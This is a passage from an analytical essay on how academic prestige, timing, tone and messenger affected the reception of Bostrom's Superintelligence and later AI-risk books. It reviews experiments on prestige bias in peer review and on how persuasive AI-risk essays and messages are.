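This shows that academic tone was not necessary for reaching a large public in 2015. It is less clear whether Urban needed Bostrom's book. A scholarly book can reach people who never read it by convincing a popular writer, who then explains it to them. The quotation at the top of the post suggests that Urban valued Bostrom's authority. However, he might have written much the same piece from the work of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, which was easy to find.

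### Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* weekly best-seller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for print and e-books combined, without a university press. This was a clearer success than that of *Superintelligence*, which appeared on a monthly list of science books. The newer book's title has none of Bostrom's qualifiers, such as "possibly" or "might". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of large-scale general AI worldwide.

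The 2025 book received mixed reviews, some much harsher than Bostrom's in 2014, when the first newspaper reviewers mostly complained that he was hard to read. *The Guardian* made the new book a book of the day, but Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in *The New York Times*, and Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that it failed to make a scientific case. An academic style may therefore still have protected an author from ridicule in 2025, even though it was no longer needed to sell books.

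The reviewers may have been reacting to the claims as much as to the tone. Bostrom asked for research and left the probability of disaster open, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction and want to stop the AI industry. Their book also came out after ChatGPT, and after eleven years in which *Superintelligence* and its admirers had made the subject familiar. Its sales show that a blunt book by authors without university posts could succeed in 2025, but not that it could have done so in 2014.

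### The missing cases

Comparing these eight works settles little, as a crude count shows. Each work can be classified by whether it has four features: an academic style, academic standing (the author's or the publisher's), a detailed argument that advanced machines would be hard to control, and a publication date after deep learning took off. The eight works cover only five of the 16 possible combinations. By this count, Bostrom's book differs from Yudkowsky's chapter and Chalmers's article only in its date, which supports the explanation based on timing. But it was also a whole book that general readers could buy and reviewers could review, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

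The most useful comparisons with *Superintelligence* are hypothetical. If Oxford University Press had published the book in 2009, its reception would have shown how much the response in 2014 depended on deep learning. Isolating Oxford's influence would require the same text to have been published in 2014 by an unknown author with a small commercial press.

Hindsight also affects the choice of works. People remember these seven because they were successful, or because somebody later looked for Bostrom's predecessors, and they forget most of the books that had similar advantages but made little impression. In 2015, for instance, MIT Press published *The Technological Singularity* by Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who had been on the panel that discussed the intelligence explosion in Puerto Rico. Shanahan had academic standing, a distinguished university press and good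 timing, and his book covers much of the same ground as Bostrom's in far fewer pages. It drew much less attention, perhaps because anyone who wanted a serious book on the subject could already buy Bostrom's.

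## Experiments on prestige and persuasion

It is too late to test how *Superintelligence* would have been received in 2014 under an unknown author's name, but a journal can send one paper to hundreds of reviewers and vary the name they see. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this with a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University in the United States, so the university stayed the same whichever name a reviewer saw. They had not posted the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

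The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers who had recently published in finance journals. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers who accepted it received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. They wrote 313 reports.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
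| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Smith's name cut the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with no name, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the information was newer and the data supported the conclusions better. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which people who already admire someone assume that person's next work is good too. Favouritism among friends was unlikely, since few reviewers would have known Smith personally and their reports were anonymous.

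For two other groups, the invitation itself named an author. Of the people who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The people who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's judged it less harshly, which offset part of the penalty.

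These effects are large, but they come from one paper, which about half the anonymous reviewers wanted to reject, and one exceptionally famous author. They also concern personal fame. Both authors had the same employer, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how much Oxford's name helped Bostrom.

### The value of a university's name

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) addresses that question more directly. It reports an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining, where 500 papers each went to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the scores of the two reviewers who could not see these details, then tested whether the other two favoured particular kinds of author more than that quality would predict.

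An author from one of the world's top 50 computer science universities multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.58. A famous author, meaning one with at least 100 papers and three at earlier meetings of the conference, multiplied them by 1.63, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. If a paper had a 20 per cent chance of a positive review, an author from a top university would raise it to about 28 per cent. If that author were also famous, the chance would be about 39 per cent.

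The names also affected which papers reviewers asked to review. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers marked those they wanted. Reviewers who could see the names marked 22 per cent fewer papers and slightly favoured those from top universities and companies.

This complicates the main result, because reviewers who could see names may have picked papers by authors whose earlier work they liked. The measure of quality is also rough, since two anonymous reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top universities were better in ways that those two reviewers missed, part of the measured effect of the university's name would be due to the quality of the papers.

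Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether an author's institution sways reviewers. The longer preprint, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), describes one by Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. Three were recognized, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so nobody knows how many would have been rejected anyway. At the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without their authors' names. Authors from the top institutions did about equally well either way, while those from middling ones did better when reviewers could see their names.

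Some of the disagreement is probably noise. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under blinded and unblinded review, partly because reviewers are inconsistent under either system. In another comparison, described in Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), hiding names reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed with one another more. A prestigious university probably helps a borderline paper, but much less than a Nobel prize does.

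### How ideas travel from prestigious departments

Prestige can also help an idea without impressing anyone, if people at prestigious places have more connections. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied one such connection, the hiring of professors, in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*. They used data on 5,032 computer scientists at 205 departments in the United States and Canada, and measured a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates as professors elsewhere.

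Morgan and colleagues first checked that ideas spread between departments through hiring. Across five research topics, they found 241 cases of a department taking up a topic for the first time. In 88 of them, or 37 per cent, the department had hired somebody who already worked on the topic, usually from a more prestigious institution. For deep learning, however, hiring accounted for no more cases than chance would predict. They suggest that the topic may have been so popular that existing staff took it up without a new hire.

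They then simulated the spread of an idea through the hiring network. Each department that adopts the idea gets one chance to pass it along each of its links, with a probability of success *p* that represents the idea's quality. Good ideas usually spread widely wherever they started, though more slowly from obscure departments. Weaker ideas spread much further if they started at a prestigious department.

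Morgan and colleagues summarise the trade-off with an "effective" probability, *p*\* = −*p* / ln(1 − *d*), where *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Ideas with the same *p*\* should spread about equally far. Since −ln(1 − *d*) is about 0.105 for the top tenth and 0.693 for the fifth tenth, an idea that starts in a top department with a 10 per cent chance of crossing each link should spread about as far as one that starts near the middle with a 66 per cent chance.

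The simulation assumes that good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere and that nobody gives an idea extra credit for its origin. The advantage comes entirely from position in the network, so a halo effect would add to it. But the size of the advantage comes from a model of North American computer science in which ideas spread through faculty hiring, and executives and ministers did not learn about superintelligence that way. The deep learning result may be more relevant to Bostrom, because it suggests that people will take up a sufficiently exciting subject without a prestigious colleague to introduce them to it.

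### Five essays and three thousand readers

The best-known experiment on persuading people about AI risk began on 22 September 2016, when Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, invited his readers to take part. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he said he had been writing a persuasive essay on the subject and wanted to know whether existing ones were better. He told participants they could stop reading whenever they got bored, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive.

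Alexander assigned each person an essay by the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays were about AI risk: Tim Urban's illustrated post, a draft of Alexander's own list of questions and answers, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether people live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names and put all five on his own site, so the experiment tested the texts without their authors' reputations. About 10 per cent of readers were still fairly sure who had written theirs.

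Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk, the main measure, rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four essays on AI risk raised concern more than the placebo did, but the differences between the four were small enough to be chance. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, though many people had dropped out by then. A commenter counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and 2,347 to the second.

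Another commenter used the published data to work out how many people each essay had persuaded.

| Essay | More convinced | No change | Less convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| Cantor | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Cohen | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Carroll (placebo) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

Half of the placebo's readers moved towards concern, even though the essay was about something else. Much of the movement in the other groups may therefore have come from thinking about the questions or wanting to be polite. By this count, an essay about AI risk persuaded only about 12 to 14 more readers in every hundred than the placebo did.

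Cantor's essay comes closest to testing academic register. He wrote in the comments that he had wanted to keep readers from asking "are you, like, a crazy person", a concern similar to Bostrom's about cranks. One reader thought the essay would reassure people that the ideas were normal, but others hated it. One called it "long, wordy, and dry", though Cantor estimated that it was only a fifth as long as the other essays. Another gave up in the second paragraph and regretted getting "the 'respectable' essay". Someone advised Cantor to study Bostrom, who wrote clearly and still got into respectable publications.

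Yet the essay persuaded nearly as many people as Urban's cartoons did. Its effect seemed to fade more over the following month, but Alexander attributed the difference to noise. For these readers, an academic style gave no visible advantage and did little immediate harm. But the essays also differed in length and argument, so the experiment did not isolate style. The readers were also unusual, since they liked Alexander's informal writing and only about 2 per cent of them had never heard of the debate about AI risk.

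### Messages and messengers in 2025 and 2026

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, isolated wording much more carefully. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems, making two versions of each with the same content. One version described the systems in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and the other avoided such terms. Before and after reading, 815 American participants answered questions about AI, including who is responsible when it causes harm and whether people might lose control of it.

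Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the two kinds of system, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and one was inconclusive. But the 97 participants who instead read articles warning of catastrophe came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control, the measure closest to Bostrom's argument. Hou and colleagues conclude that content may matter more than style. Their experiment supports this for one feature of style, but they did not test hedges, endnotes or definitions.

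Other studies varied the message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry throughout. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people, while jobs and children were the strongest. These results suggest that a warning like Bostrom's can raise concern, but that other themes may be better for building a mass movement.

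There is less evidence on whether the messenger matters. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and told some of them that a human expert had written the messages. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and that the authorship label made no difference even though most people believed it.

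Unlike that experiment, the one behind Zhang's (2026) *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* was about AI risk. Each of 635 Chinese adults received information from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang measured their fear of AI and how credible they found the information, but the dataset consists of raw answers, not estimates of how much the source mattered.

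In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to persuade specialists. He surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI, mostly academic researchers, and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. No text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, although readers rated Russell's the most plausible. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so each group was small and Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Russell's text also differed from the others in argument and tone, so his reputation alone can't be credited for its better rating.

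In Field's survey, one participant complained that a text extrapolated from past trends the way Kurzweil's books had. Bostrom had tried to avoid that association in his first chapter. Only 21 per cent of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well, a decade after *Superintelligence* had devoted much of a chapter to it.

### From reviewers and survey panels to executives

None of these experiments used *Superintelligence*, and none recruited chief executives or ministers. The results on prestige probably apply best to the decision to start reading. An executive choosing a book, like a researcher deciding whether to review a paper, must commit hours before knowing whether the text is worth it. Smith's name raised the share of researchers who agreed to review by about a quarter. Oxford's name probably did less, since Bostrom was much less famous than a Nobel laureate and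 the evidence on university prestige is weaker.

Executives also knew less about AI than Smith's reviewers knew about finance, so they had more reason to rely on the author's name. The participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment were not specialists either, and the label "human expert" did not sway them. But most people can form an opinion about paying student athletes more easily than they can judge 300 pages on machine intelligence, and an unnamed expert is a weaker credential than an Oxford professor.

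The experiments on tone apply less well to a long book, because a participant can tolerate dull prose for ten minutes, but a reader who dislikes the book's style will probably stop. In addition, nearly all of Alexander's readers knew about the debate by 2016, so they had less need of an academic style to reassure them that the subject was respectable. An executive who first met the idea in 2014 may have needed more reassurance, and may also have been easier to persuade.

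*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some support for this. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. But there was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the book. In Alexander's experiment, people with little knowledge of the subject moved by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, a difference he did not consider meaningful.

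The surveys also asked for private opinions, and none of these experiments measured willingness to speak publicly or spend money. Participants were anonymous, so they risked nothing by choosing a higher number. A minister who finds Bostrom's argument convincing can still fear being taken for a crank, because he or she has to defend any warning about superintelligent machines in public. A sober book from a famous press could make that easier without changing what the minister believes.

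Average changes in opinion are also a poor measure of influence that depends on a few powerful readers. If a book persuaded one billionaire to fund research but did not change the opinions of 999 other readers, a survey of all 1,000 would find almost no average effect.
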